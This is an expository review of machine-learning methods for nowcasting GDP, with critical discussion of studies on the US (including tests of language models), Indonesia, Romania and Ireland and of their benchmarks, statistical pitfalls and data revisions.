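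| Method | 1972–83, last month | 1972–83, two months later | 2005–10, last month | 2005–10, two months later | 2016–21, last month | 2016–21, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
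| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| MIDAS | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

When RMSE is averaged over five dates, from the first month of the quarter to two months after its end, the LSTM had the lowest error in the second and third periods. The Bayesian model was best in the first and second best in the other two. The LSTM beat both tree ensembles in all three periods. The feed-forward network beat them in the last two but did worse than both in the first, when it had only 100 quarters of training data.

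The trees improved sharply between the two dates. During the quarter, they were hardly better than the ARMA model in the first period and worse in the second. Two months later, they beat the LSTM by a wide margin in the first period and came close to it in the second. But BEA had published its advance estimate by then, so the improvement came too late to help a forecaster.

According to Hopp, the trees relied mostly on the latest data, and their earlier nowcasts stayed close to average growth. This is the problem with missing months described above. Hopp also tried training a separate model for each date, which particularly helped boosted trees. The trees' poor results therefore came partly from using one model, trained on complete quarters, for every date.

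The test gave the ARMA and vector autoregressions an advantage because Hopp re-estimated them as it went on, but kept the trees, networks and ridge regression fixed from the start of each test period. Hopp considers this advantage minimal because the training samples span decades.

A central bank has to explain why its nowcast has changed, so the size of revisions matters as well as accuracy. Hopp measured the average revision from one month to the next. The LSTM's revisions averaged between 0.12 and 0.30 points across the three periods, and the Bayesian model's between 0.30 and 0.52. The Bayesian model made the largest revisions of all 12 methods in the second and third periods.

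### How two pandemic quarters changed the rankings

GDP fell by about 9% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 7.5% in the third, according to the figures at the time. If a forecast always equaled average growth, those two quarters would account for roughly 95% of its total squared error in Hopp's last test period, 2016 to 2021. The RMSE ranking for that period therefore mostly reflects how well each method predicted growth in those two quarters.

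The ranking was quite different before 2020. Hopp notes that the ARMA model was the best of the 12 methods in the calm quarters from 2016 to 2019. After the collapse in the second quarter of 2020, it reacted by predicting large declines for the third, when growth was the highest on record. This very large error makes every other method's RMSE look better relative to the ARMA model's.

The random forest and the boosted trees failed because the collapse was far outside the range of their training data, where the largest quarterly fall was about 2.6%, in early 1958. Hopp found that boosted trees predicted only small contractions, despite strong negative signals in the data.

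Shrinking coefficients usually helps, but it made forecasts less accurate in the last period. During the financial crisis, ordinary linear regression had an average relative RMSE of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for ridge. In the last period, linear regression ranked third among the 12 methods with 0.48, while ridge had 0.55. Almost every indicator collapsed at once in 2020, so a model with large coefficients was more likely to forecast a large enough fall.

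The LSTM did well partly because it became accurate earlier in the quarter. With the data available in the middle month, its relative RMSE in the last period was already 0.19, against 0.61 for the Bayesian model. A month later, the Bayesian model was more accurate. Such an early warning would have been valuable in May 2020, but the evidence comes from only one episode.

### Does an LSTM's memory help?

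The LSTM beat the feed-forward network in all three of Hopp's test periods, but this does not show that long-term memory was the reason, because the networks also differed in their software and in how they received the monthly data. Németh and Hadházi test this more directly by comparing five types of network and varying how many months of data each one receives.

Two of their networks are the feed-forward network and the LSTM. The third is the simplest recurrent network, known as an Elman network, which has a hidden state but no gates. The fourth, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), is a lighter relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state. The last is a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides a short filter along the months. With a filter of $k$ months, a hidden unit for month $t$ is

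$$h_t=S\Big(b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{d=0}^{k-1}w_{i,d}\,x_{i,t-d}\Big)$$

The weights $w_{i,d}$ are the same for every $t$, so the network responds to the same short pattern wherever it occurs. A three-month filter applied to eight months of data gives six values of $h_t$. A feed-forward network has separate weights for each month.

The table shows how many weights the first layer needs with 134 indicators and ten hidden units or filters. The actual numbers are smaller because Németh and Hadházi use a compression layer, which the table leaves out.

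| Network | 8 months of data | 18 months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 10,730 | 24,130 |
| Convolutional, three-month filters | 4,030 | 4,030 |
| Elman | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| GRU | 4,350 | 4,350 |
| LSTM | 5,800 | 5,800 |

Németh and Hadházi took their indicators from FRED-MD, the monthly counterpart of FRED-QD, and made nowcasts with one, two and three months of data from the quarter. Their first test period covers 32 calm quarters, from 2012 to 2019. Their second adds the 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022, so any difference in how the models rank across the two periods comes from those 12.

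In the calm period, the GRU was the most accurate, using eight months of data. The convolutional network did best with 18 months. Both beat a forecast of constant growth at the 5% significance level. Using more months of data helped most of the networks, but only up to about 18 months. The feed-forward network did best with eight months at every stage of the quarter, as expected from its number of weights.

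When the data included the pandemic, the convolutional network performed best, and every network did better with shorter sequences. The LSTM and the GRU did worse than even the Elman network. Németh and Hadházi conclude that the ability to learn long-term dependencies is not important for nowcasting GDP, and that the added complexity makes networks generalise less well.

The GRU's better accuracy in the calm period does not contradict this, because it needed only eight months of data. Gates have less fading to prevent in a short sequence. In the earlier example of a simple recurrent network, a signal that shrinks to 2% over 18 months is still at 17% after eight. The gates may also help in other ways, such as reducing the effect of an unusual month.

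During the pandemic, Hopp's LSTM was the best of 12 methods, while Németh and Hadházi's was among the worst of five. The number of indicators may explain part of the difference. An LSTM layer with ten hidden units has 1,560 weights when it takes 28 inputs, about a quarter as many as when it takes 134. But both results depend heavily on the same two quarters, and networks with similar records in normal times can extrapolate very differently, so these results are not enough to tell whether LSTMs are better in crises.

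### Seventy specifications and 257 predictors

The studies so far changed the method and the treatment of monthly data at the same time. Karagiannakis varied them separately, testing more than 70 specifications from 13 classes of machine learning method. The classes include random forests, boosted trees, an LSTM and many penalised regressions. Karagiannakis tested most classes with different versions of the same 257 predictors: averaged to quarters, in separate monthly columns, or combined with the Legendre weights. Some specifications use only factors.

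The pseudo-real-time test covers 18 years. One version makes a nowcast once a quarter, and the other makes one at the end of every month.

Machine learning methods could beat the benchmarks for both the current quarter and the next. But the specifications that most consistently ranked near the top were often linear or built from linear parts, and many used quarterly factors or monthly data. No single way of preparing the data was best for every method.

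Boosting with only linear steps, like those in Goulet Coulombe's LGB+, was consistently among the best methods when quarterly factors were its only predictors, particularly for nowcasts. Bagged linear regressions, which average regressions fitted to bootstrap samples, consistently ranked in the top quarter with almost any version of the data.

Soybilgen and Yazgan's trees beat linear factor models, but Karagiannakis's results suggest that boosting can also do well on factors without trees. So some of the trees' advantage may come from selecting and averaging, which boosting does with or without trees.

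With more than 70 specifications compared over about 72 quarters, the best result is probably partly due to luck. A method that stays in the top 25% across different datasets and error measures is less likely to be there by chance, so the finding about bagged regressions is more reliable than any individual ranking.

In the master's thesis *Nowcasting US GDP growth using Machine Learning* (Erasmus University Rotterdam), Droogh (2022) also tested random forests, XGBoost and an LSTM in a real-time application. Droogh concluded that machine learning models can outperform popular statistical ones.

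### Language models as nowcasters

Large language models can nowcast without being trained on a table of past quarters. A researcher asks for an estimate, and the model searches the web for recent data and commentary. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3. Each produced a new nowcast every hour until the official release. The targets included annualized US GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

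A test on past quarters would have been worthless for this purpose, because the models could find the published growth rates through web search and their training text may already contain them. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date works only partly. Zhao and colleagues therefore scored only nowcasts made before BEA published the growth rate. The models also had to work with first estimates of recent data, because later revisions did not exist yet.

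GPT-5's nowcasts of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 were between 2.1% and 2.3% before BEA published its figure of 2.0%, and they moved to 2.0% within a day of the release. If the model had looked up published figures like this in a historical test, its forecasts would have wrongly appeared excellent.

The models could still have copied other nowcasts, since several Federal Reserve banks publish theirs online. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow estimates the components of GDP with bridge equations, and the New York Fed uses a dynamic factor model. Daily changes in GPT-5's nowcasts had a correlation of −0.03 with those in GDPNow and 0.17 with those in the New York Fed's nowcast. Zhao and colleagues would expect a correlation of 0.8 or more if GPT-5 were copying. GPT-5's large revisions did not cluster around GDPNow's updates either.

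To compare the nowcasts, Zhao and colleagues simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where each contract covers a range of growth rates. Every hour, they staked one dollar on the range that contained a model's latest nowcast. If a contract costs 11 cents and wins, a one-dollar bet returns about nine dollars. Bets therefore return more when a nowcast falls in the correct range before the market favors that range.

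For growth in the first quarter of 2026, the New York Fed's nowcast earned the most. The two Qwen models came next, then Claude Sonnet 4.5, which earned slightly more than GDPNow. GPT-5 earned less than GDPNow but still made a profit. The St. Louis Fed's nowcast lost money throughout.

This is weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets in the March window alone, but they all depended on the same growth rate. Actual growth was 2.0%, at the bottom of the winning range of 2.0% to 2.5%. A nowcast of 1.9% would have lost every bet despite being off by only 0.1 points, while a nowcast of 2.4% would have won despite being off by 0.4.

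The models did less well against economists on ordinary forecast errors. The Bloomberg consensus for first-quarter growth was close to the official figure from the start, and no model materially improved on it. For the last quarter of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's final nowcast was 4.24% and the consensus was 2.8%. BEA's first estimate was 1.4%, so the model's error was twice as large as the economists'.

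GPT-5's explanations also contain a basic mistake. In one, it started from GDP of 24,066 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026 and applied an annualized growth rate of 1.3% as if it were growth in a single quarter. This gave 24,379 billion, when the correct result is about 24,144 billion. GPT-5 then lowered its figure "modestly" to 24,050 billion because of mixed signals, so it ended up forecasting a slight contraction instead of growth.

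## Indonesia: six methods trained on at most 40 quarters

Muchisha and colleagues trained their models on between 15 and 40 quarters of Indonesian data, compared with at least 45 quarters in the US tests. Their random forest was the most accurate of six machine learning methods, with an RMSE less than half that of an AR(1). However, the growth rates they forecast almost certainly contain a strong seasonal pattern, which an AR(1) cannot follow. A rule that repeats growth from the same quarter of the previous year is more accurate than all six methods.

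### Ninety-five inputs

The data include 18 quarterly indicators, among them household and government consumption, investment, exports, the output of farming, industry and services, foreign debt, and surveys of consumers and businesses. For each indicator, and for GDP growth itself, the models use the values from one, two, three, four and eight quarters earlier, for a total of 95 inputs.

The test covers the 26 quarters from the third quarter of 2013 to the end of 2019. The training window starts in the last quarter of 2009 and expands from 15 quarters for the first forecast to 40 for the last. The usable window may be shorter, because the eight-quarter lag needs data from two years before each training quarter. If Muchisha and colleagues did not fill those values from earlier data, only seven quarters were usable for the first forecast and 32 for the last.

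With so few quarters, useless inputs can appear to predict growth well by chance. If all 95 inputs were independent random numbers, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.66 with growth over 15 quarters, and about 0.42 over 40. How well each method avoids relying on such inputs depends on its settings, and the paper does not report how these were chosen.

These are one-quarter-ahead forecasts, because every input is at least one quarter old. Muchisha and colleagues call them nowcasts, the term also used in the New Zealand study that inspired the design. Indonesia publishes GDP about five weeks after a quarter ends, so a forecaster could run the models for the third quarter in early August, using data only up to the end of June.

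### Results for the six methods

Five of the six methods are familiar from the US tests. The sixth, the support vector machine, ignores errors smaller than a tolerance $\epsilon$ and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size. It chooses weights $w$ and an intercept to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_t \max\big(0,\;|y_t-\hat{y}_t|-\epsilon\big)$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets how much errors count relative to that term. Muchisha and colleagues use the method with a Gaussian kernel, like the one in Goulet Coulombe's kernel ridge regression, so it can fit curves.

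| Method | RMSE | MAE | Correlation with actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.273 | 0.923 | 0.89 |
| Elastic net | 1.312 | 0.989 | 0.87 |
| Support vector machine | 1.352 | 0.973 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 1.358 | 1.034 | 0.88 |
| Ridge regression | 1.622 | 1.400 | 0.86 |
| Lasso | 1.703 | 1.108 | 0.77 |
| AR(1) | 2.725 | 2.549 | −0.28 |

The first four methods are too close to rank. The forest's RMSE is 6% below the network's, and under the assumptions used earlier, a Diebold-Mariano test on 26 quarters would detect even a true 10% difference in RMSE only about 14% of the time.

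The lasso ranks last among the six because of large forecast errors in two quarters. Its MAE is well below ridge regression's, although its RMSE is higher. Ridge's forecasts rose and fell with actual growth, as their high correlation indicates, but they often got the size of the movement wrong.

### Combining the forest and the network

Muchisha and colleagues then averaged the forecasts of several methods. The average of the forest and the network had an RMSE of 1.070, which is 16% below the forest's own. The gain is large because the two methods tended to make different errors. If their RMSEs are $a$ and $b$, the RMSE of the average is

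$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2\rho ab}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, measured around zero so that it includes any bias they share. The published RMSEs are enough to work out $\rho$ for each pair.

| Averaged with the forest | Its own RMSE | Implied error correlation with the forest | RMSE of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.358 | 0.32 | 1.070 |
| Support vector machine | 1.352 | 0.72 | 1.218 |
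| Elastic net | 1.312 | 0.81 | 1.230 |

The network was the least accurate of the three models paired with the forest, but it improved the forest's forecasts the most. If its errors had been as closely correlated with the forest's as the elastic net's were, the average of the two forecasts would have had an RMSE of about 1.25.

The correlation is probably low because forests and networks produce forecasts in such different ways, and because part of a network's error comes from its random starting weights, which no other method shares. If Muchisha and colleagues trained the network only once, more runs of it might have brought some of the same gain as adding the forest.

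Averaging all four leading methods gave an RMSE of 1.092, compared with 1.232 without the network. Adding the two methods that resembled the forest did not improve on the average of the forest and the network alone.

### Weights fitted to the test results

The lowest RMSE in the paper, 1.024, comes from a weighted combination. Muchisha and colleagues regressed actual growth on the six methods' forecasts with a lasso and used the coefficients as weights:

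$$\hat{y}=-0.235+0.400\,\text{forest}+0.390\,\text{network}+0.255\,\text{ridge}+0.082\,\text{lasso}+0.020\,\text{SVM}$$

The elastic net received a weight of zero. Muchisha and colleagues estimated the weights by regression on the same 26 quarters they used to score the combination, so its score of 1.024 measures how well the weights fit known outcomes. A forecaster in 2013 could not have had these weights. They also add up to 1.147, which stretches the forecasts by about 15% to correct for their having been too flat in those quarters.

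Akaike's final prediction error gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It multiplies the mean squared error by $(n+k)/(n-k)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of fitted coefficients. With 26 quarters and six coefficients, including the intercept, the adjustment raises the RMSE from 1.024 to about 1.30, slightly worse than the forest alone. The adjustment is only approximate for a lasso. A proper test would have fitted the weights for each quarter using only forecasts and outcomes from earlier quarters.

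Equal weights largely avoid this problem. Muchisha and colleagues chose which methods to combine after seeing their scores, but they did not fit the weights to the outcomes. Better weights would have helped little anyway. For the forest and the network, the best weights in hindsight, about 55% and 45%, would have lowered the RMSE only from 1.070 to 1.068.

### A benchmark that cannot follow the seasons

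An average miss of 2.5 points is surprisingly large for an AR(1) in Indonesia, which has had one of the steadiest growth rates in the world by the usual measure, year-on-year growth in real GDP. That rate stayed between 4.66% and 5.27% from the start of 2014 to the first quarter of 2019, according to the website Indonesia Investments. A constant forecast of 5% would never have missed by more than 0.34 points in that period, so Muchisha and colleagues must have forecast a different series.

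Growth over the previous quarter, without seasonal adjustment, varies far more. Real GDP grew by 4.03% in the second quarter of 2016 and by 3.20% in the third, according to *Economic Growth of Indonesia Third Quarter 2016* (2016) from BPS, the national statistical office. GDP usually shrinks in the fourth quarter. The fourth-quarter fall was 1.69% in 2018, according to Reuters' *Indonesia's GDP growth in Q4 slightly better than expectations* (2019), and 1.74% in 2019, according to Reuters' *Indonesia fourth-quarter GDP growth slowest in three years* (2020).

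Harvests and government budgets explain much of the pattern. In the second quarter of 2016, output from farming, forestry and fishing rose by 12%, which contributed about 1.5 percentage points of the 4.03% growth. When the same growth is broken down by spending, government consumption rose by 35% and contributed about 2.2 percentage points.

FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has unadjusted figures for the whole test period. The table gives average growth from one quarter to the next, first from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product for Indonesia* (2025) and then from its *Nominal Gross Domestic Product for Indonesia* (2025). Nominal GDP is the value of output at current prices, so its growth includes inflation.

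| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −0.3% | 4.0% | 3.2% | −1.8% |
| Nominal GDP | 0.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% | −1.0% |

An AR(1) is almost useless for such a series because the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next is close to zero. High growth in the second quarter is followed by more high growth, but high growth in the third is followed by a fall, and these effects cancel out over the full year. For nominal growth, a constant forecast equal to the test period's average of 2.1% would have had an RMSE of 2.60, lower than the 2.725 that Muchisha and colleagues report for their AR(1).

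The paper's target was probably nominal growth, since its appendix labels the series "Gross Domestic Product Current Price". An AR(1) re-estimated each quarter on the nominal series from FRED has an RMSE of 2.75, an MAE of 2.55 and a correlation of −0.28 with actual growth, all very close to the published results. On the real series, its RMSE is about 2.5. The target could still have been real growth, because two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Nowcasting Indonesia's GDP Growth* (Alifatussaadah, Primariesty and colleagues), which nowcasts quarter-to-quarter real growth.

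### Last year's growth as a forecast

The "same quarter last year" rule beats all six methods whichever series they forecast. Its RMSE is 0.16, about an eighth of the forest's, if the target was real growth, and 1.17, 8% below the forest's, if it was nominal growth. The next table uses nominal growth and adds a second rule, which averages growth in the same quarter of the previous two years.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE |
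|---|---|---|
| Same quarter, average of last two years | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Lasso-weighted combination, fitted to the test results | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Average of forest and network | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| Same quarter last year | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| AR(1) | 2.73 | 2.55 |

The two rules use only growth four and eight quarters earlier. Both values were among the forest's 95 inputs, yet its forecasts were less accurate than a simple average. Both rules were scored on revised data, which differ slightly from the data Muchisha and colleagues had, but the revisions seem to have changed growth rates little. For example, nominal growth in the third quarter of 2016 was 4.28% in both the 2016 BPS release and the current data.

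The small sample helps to explain the forest's difficulty. Fifteen quarters contain only three or four examples of each season. With the usual minimum of five quarters per leaf, a tree has at most three leaves to cover four seasons, so some of its forecasts must average a season of growth with a season of decline. The problem lessens as the window expands, since 40 quarters contain ten examples of each season.

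Seasonal averages account for about 93% of the variation in nominal growth over the test period. The ranking of the six methods therefore mostly reflects how quickly each one learned the seasonal pattern, and is weak evidence of whether it could detect a change in the economy. The comparison with the AR(1) is even less informative, because any method with access to growth four quarters earlier had a very large advantage over it.

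The nominal comparison is less certain because one quarter accounts for about a third of the "same quarter last year" rule's total squared error. Growth was 6.3% in the third quarter of 2013, after 2.8% a year earlier. With only 26 quarters, the rule's 8% advantage over the forest could be luck. The 0.92 for the two-year average is harder to dismiss as luck, though it is one of many such rules and was not chosen before the test.

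### A linear regression that beats a network

Widjaja, Soo and Lawardi (2023), in *Predicting Indonesia's Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, reached a different conclusion about neural networks. They compared a network with linear regression and the nearest-neighbour method, which averages the outcomes of the $k$ past quarters most similar to the present one. They used 42 quarters from 2010 to 2022 for training and ten for testing. Linear regression had an RMSE of 15 trillion rupiah, the network 42 trillion and nearest neighbours 221 trillion. GDP was about 3,000 trillion rupiah at the end of 2022, so the regression's RMSE was about 0.5% of GDP.

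Widjaja and colleagues predict the level of GDP from net exports, household consumption, government spending and changes in inventories in the same quarter. Together with fixed investment, which they left out, these components add up to GDP by definition, so a linear equation already has the right form. A forecaster would not know the components before the quarter's GDP was also available, so the study does not compare how well the methods forecast.

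The network's reported MAE, 0.56, is higher than its RMSE, which is impossible if both were calculated from the same errors. Widjaja and colleagues also seem to have chosen $k$ on the test data. The error that led them to pick one neighbour, 1.435, matches the test MAE they report for the method, 1.4345, after rounding.

In an earlier study, *Predicting GDP of Indonesia Using K-Nearest Neighbour Regression*, Priambodo, Rahayu and colleagues (2019) used nearest neighbours to predict GDP around the 1998 crisis from data for 1980 to 2002, including rice prices, exchange rates and the value of oil exports. The method beat both a neural network and linear regression. Like a random forest, it cannot forecast outside the range of past outcomes, but this matters less when a crisis pushes output back to levels seen before.

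### Pandemic data and a larger sample

Sa'adah and Wibowo (2020) used an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network to predict Indonesian GDP during the pandemic. *Deep Learning for Multi-Country GDP Prediction* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites accuracy rates of 80% to 90% as a sign that these networks handle sudden changes well. The rates are hard to interpret without a benchmark. If they mean that the predicted level of GDP was off by 10% to 20%, a forecast of no change would have been better, because even in the second quarter of 2020 real GDP was only 4.2% below the previous quarter, without seasonal adjustment.

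Xie and colleagues pooled Indonesia with 20 other large economies to get more data. Their quarterly data from 1995 to 2019 provided 787 training observations, roughly 20 times as many as Muchisha and colleagues had. Linear regression was generally more accurate than deep learning when the models used only past growth, but generally less accurate than an LSTM when they also used economic indicators such as retail sales, trade and unemployment.

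The networks' advantage was clearest when Xie and colleagues estimated growth from 20 indicators for the same quarter. A feed-forward network had an RMSE of 1.31, against 2.26 for linear regression with no penalty on its coefficients. A ridge or lasso model might have had a smaller error than the unpenalized regression. Xie and colleagues also scaled each input by its highest and lowest values in the training and test data combined, which gave the models a little information about the test period. These scores pool 21 countries, so they do not show that a network would forecast Indonesian growth better than a seasonal rule.

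## Ireland: neural networks where multinationals distort GDP

Irish GDP is hard to predict because a few multinational companies can move it by several per cent in a quarter with little effect on Irish jobs or spending. Indonesia's GDP growth was easier to predict because most of it followed a seasonal pattern. Two studies have tried neural networks on Irish GDP, both of them master's-level projects. A linear model did best in one and a random forest in the other. Irish institutions now mostly forecast a different measure.

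### How a few companies move GDP

GDP includes exports minus imports, so it depends on where companies record their sales. In *A Monthly Indicator of Economic Activity for Ireland*, Central Bank of Ireland economists Conefrey and Walsh (2018) describe contract manufacturing, in which a company in Ireland pays a foreign firm to make its goods. The goods never pass through Ireland, but their sale counts as an Irish export and the manufacturing fee as an import of services. If the company sells the goods for €100 million and pays €30 million to have them made, Irish GDP rises by €70 million.

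Intellectual property has a similar effect. When a multinational moves patents to an Irish subsidiary, the income from them becomes part of Irish output. Large transfers like this in 2015 led the Central Statistics Office (CSO) to announce in July 2016 that real GDP had grown by 26.3% that year.

The next surge came in early 2025, when drug companies rushed exports to the United States before new tariffs took effect. GDP in the first half of the year was 18.5% higher than a year earlier, while the domestic economy grew by 3.8%, according to RTÉ's *Exports push GDP 18.5% higher in first half of 2025* (2025). In early 2026, GDP was still falling back from this surge, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish GDP falls 12.1% driven by contraction in pharmaceuticals*.

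In the CSO's *Preliminary GDP Estimate Quarter 3 2026* (2026), quarter-on-quarter growth ranges from −7.8% to 10.2% over the 15 quarters since the start of 2023. Forecasting the average, 0.8%, every quarter would have given an RMSE of 5.0 percentage points. An AR(1) could hardly have done better, because the correlation between one quarter's growth and the next is about −0.1.

The official figures are also unusually unstable. On 29 April 2026, the CSO (2026) estimated that GDP had fallen by 2.0% in the first quarter. It revised the fall to 12.1% on 4 June and to 7.0% on 2 July. Between June and July, the estimated fall in the output of multinational-dominated industry shrank from 35.0% to 12.0%. A model that forecast a 7% fall in GDP would have missed the first two figures by about five percentage points and matched the third.

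The estimate of annual growth for 2025 also changed. The Irish Times' *Economy grows by almost 13% in GDP terms last year* (2026) reported a preliminary figure of 12.6%, which the CSO (2026) had lowered to 8.0% by July.

### Modified domestic demand

Many Irish institutions prefer to follow modified domestic demand (MDD), which leaves out exports and imports altogether:

$$\text{MDD}=C+G+(I-I_{\text{aircraft}}-I_{\text{IP}})$$

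$C$ is personal spending, $G$ is government spending and $I$ is investment. The two items subtracted from investment are aircraft bought by leasing companies and intellectual property that multinationals bring in from abroad. Subtracting the intellectual property made a large difference in 2025, when unadjusted domestic demand rose by over 15% and MDD rose by just under 5%. A CSO statistician attributed the larger rise to investment in intangible assets (Irish Examiner's *Ireland's GDP rises by 12% despite year of economic shocks* (2026)).

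Egan (2021), in *Nowcasting Modified Domestic Demand using Monthly Indicators*, writes that the Central Bank, the Department of Finance and the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) consider MDD a more accurate guide to underlying activity than GDP. The table shows how far quarter-on-quarter growth in the two measures can differ. The first full accounts appear about two months after a quarter ends.

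| Quarter | GDP, first full accounts | GDP, October 2026 figures | MDD, first full accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | −0.3% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Q4 2025 | −3.8% | −3.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | −12.1% | −7.8% | 0.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 10.2% | 10.2% | −0.8% |

In the first full accounts, GDP and modified domestic demand (MDD) moved in opposite directions in all four quarters. A model that perfectly tracked Irish retail sales, employment and construction would have predicted the wrong sign for GDP growth each time.

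MDD is steadier than GDP, but it can still be revised heavily. Irish Examiner's *Domestic economy grows 3.1% in first six months of the year* (2026) reports that the CSO lowered its estimate of MDD growth for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.6% to 0.3% and then raised it to 1.7%. The upward revision is large for a series that usually moves by a point or two. MDD also includes multinationals' spending on buildings and equipment. In *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance*, a column on the 2025 accounts, the economist David McNamara links MDD's 4.7% growth that year partly to such investment.

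The CSO cannot drop GDP, because Eurostat needs the Irish figure for its early estimates. In January 2023, Ireland began publishing a flash estimate of GDP 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to IFSC.ie's *Minister McGrath welcomes the CSO’s first ‘flash’ quarterly estimate of GDP* (2023). Modified domestic demand (MDD) comes out a month after the flash estimate.

### Tuned LSTMs against ARIMA

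J. Flannery's master's capstone project at CCT College Dublin, *Recurrent Neural Networks for flash GDP estimates in Ireland* (2023), examined whether LSTMs could improve flash estimates, which depend heavily on models. It compared extensively tuned LSTMs with a vector autoregression and two kinds of ARIMA model.

An ARIMA model is an ARMA model for the change in a series instead of its level. With explanatory variables, one common form is

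$$\Delta y_t=c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\,\Delta y_{t-i}+\sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j\,e_{t-j}+\sum_k\beta_k x_{k,t}+e_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in GDP since the previous quarter, the $e_{t-j}$ are the model's past errors, and the $x_{k,t}$ are indicators for the current quarter, such as retail sales. A plain ARIMA model has no $x$ terms.

The project used walk-forward validation, which takes the test quarters one at a time, in order. ARIMA with explanatory variables gave the most accurate estimates. The project also drew on interviews with experts about how Ireland produces its flash estimates and recommended adding more explanatory variables to ARIMA models.

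This result is probably due partly to the data each model can use, as well as to linearity. ARIMA with explanatory variables can use retail sales data from the quarter it is estimating, which a standard vector autoregression cannot. Simple linear models also performed well against an LSTM in a test on the G7 countries.

### An LSTM that won in Romania

Oancea (2025), in *Advancing GDP Forecasting*, cites the CCT project but reaches the opposite conclusion about LSTMs, using Romanian data. The paper compares an LSTM with a seasonal ARIMA model (SARIMA), which adds terms linking each quarter to the same quarter a year earlier. Both models predicted the level of seasonally unadjusted real GDP from its past values alone.

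The LSTM's average error was 1.96% of GDP, compared with 2.56% for the SARIMA model, and its RMSE was 13% lower. But the comparison covers only the four quarters of 2023. Under the assumptions used earlier, a Diebold-Mariano test on four quarters would detect a true 10% difference in RMSE about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would find a difference by chance if there were none.

The network is also very large for its data. Two LSTM layers of 250 units with a single input series have about 753,000 weights, and Oancea trained them on 112 quarters. Dropout and a penalty on large weights limit overfitting, but four test quarters are too few to show whether they limit it enough.

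The SARIMA model may have been a weak benchmark. Its reported settings take two ordinary differences of the data, which means modelling the change in the change, plus a seasonal difference. One ordinary and one seasonal difference are usually enough for GDP. With the extra ordinary difference, long-range forecasts follow a curve, so they can carry a brief acceleration in the data into the future. Oancea chose the settings by AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. AIC scores are not comparable between models that difference the data a different number of times, so they are a poor guide to how many differences to take.

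### A random forest on shuffled data

Ronan Flannery's earlier master's project at the National College of Ireland, *A Machine Learning Approach to Predicting Gross Domestic Product* (2020), compared a random forest with a multilayer perceptron, another name for a feed-forward network. The data cover Ireland and seven other European countries from 2000 to 2019. The inputs include confidence surveys, interest rates, unemployment, trade, election dates and the previous quarter's GDP. The random forest had an $R^2$ of 0.98 and the network 0.94.

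These scores probably come from a test that ignores time order. Flannery used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and split it with a function from the scikit-learn software library that shuffles rows by default. Flannery does not mention keeping the rows in order, so a model could have been trained on 2015 and 2017 and tested on 2016.

The monthly format makes the problem worse. GDP is quarterly, so three monthly rows presumably share each GDP figure. After a random split, about 91% of test rows would have at least one other month of the same quarter in the training data. A forest can do well on such a test by matching a test row to a near-identical training row and repeating its GDP figure, which may explain the forest's lead over the network.

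Pooling countries of very different sizes also inflates $R^2$. In an invented example, one country's GDP is spread evenly between 3,000 and 4,000 billion dollars over the period and another's between 200 and 300 billion. A forecast that always predicted each country's average GDP would have an $R^2$ of 0.98 without ever predicting growth. Neither score is therefore much evidence of how well a model forecasts Irish growth.

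The network's forecasts for 2020 are more informative because they fall outside the 2000 to 2019 data. For the first quarter, they were fairly close for Germany and Finland but clearly inaccurate for Ireland. For the second quarter, the network predicted a rise in Irish GDP despite the pandemic, which Flannery attributes to a jump in pharmaceutical exports in March 2020. Flannery also tried an LSTM but dropped it because its validation results were inconsistent.

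### Factor models of the domestic economy

Early Irish nowcasting work, such as *Nowcasting Irish GDP*, used dynamic factors to predict GDP itself. Later models from the Central Bank and the ESRI predict a different target and leave out indicators that multinationals distort. For example, both use industrial production in traditional sectors instead of total industrial production.

Egan, at the ESRI, condensed 52 monthly series into a single factor. Its correlation with GDP growth was 0.89 from 2004 to 2012 but only 0.27 from 2013 to 2020, so the share of variation it could explain fell from 79% to 7%. The factor still followed the domestic economy after GDP stopped doing so, and its correlation with growth in modified domestic demand (MDD) rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

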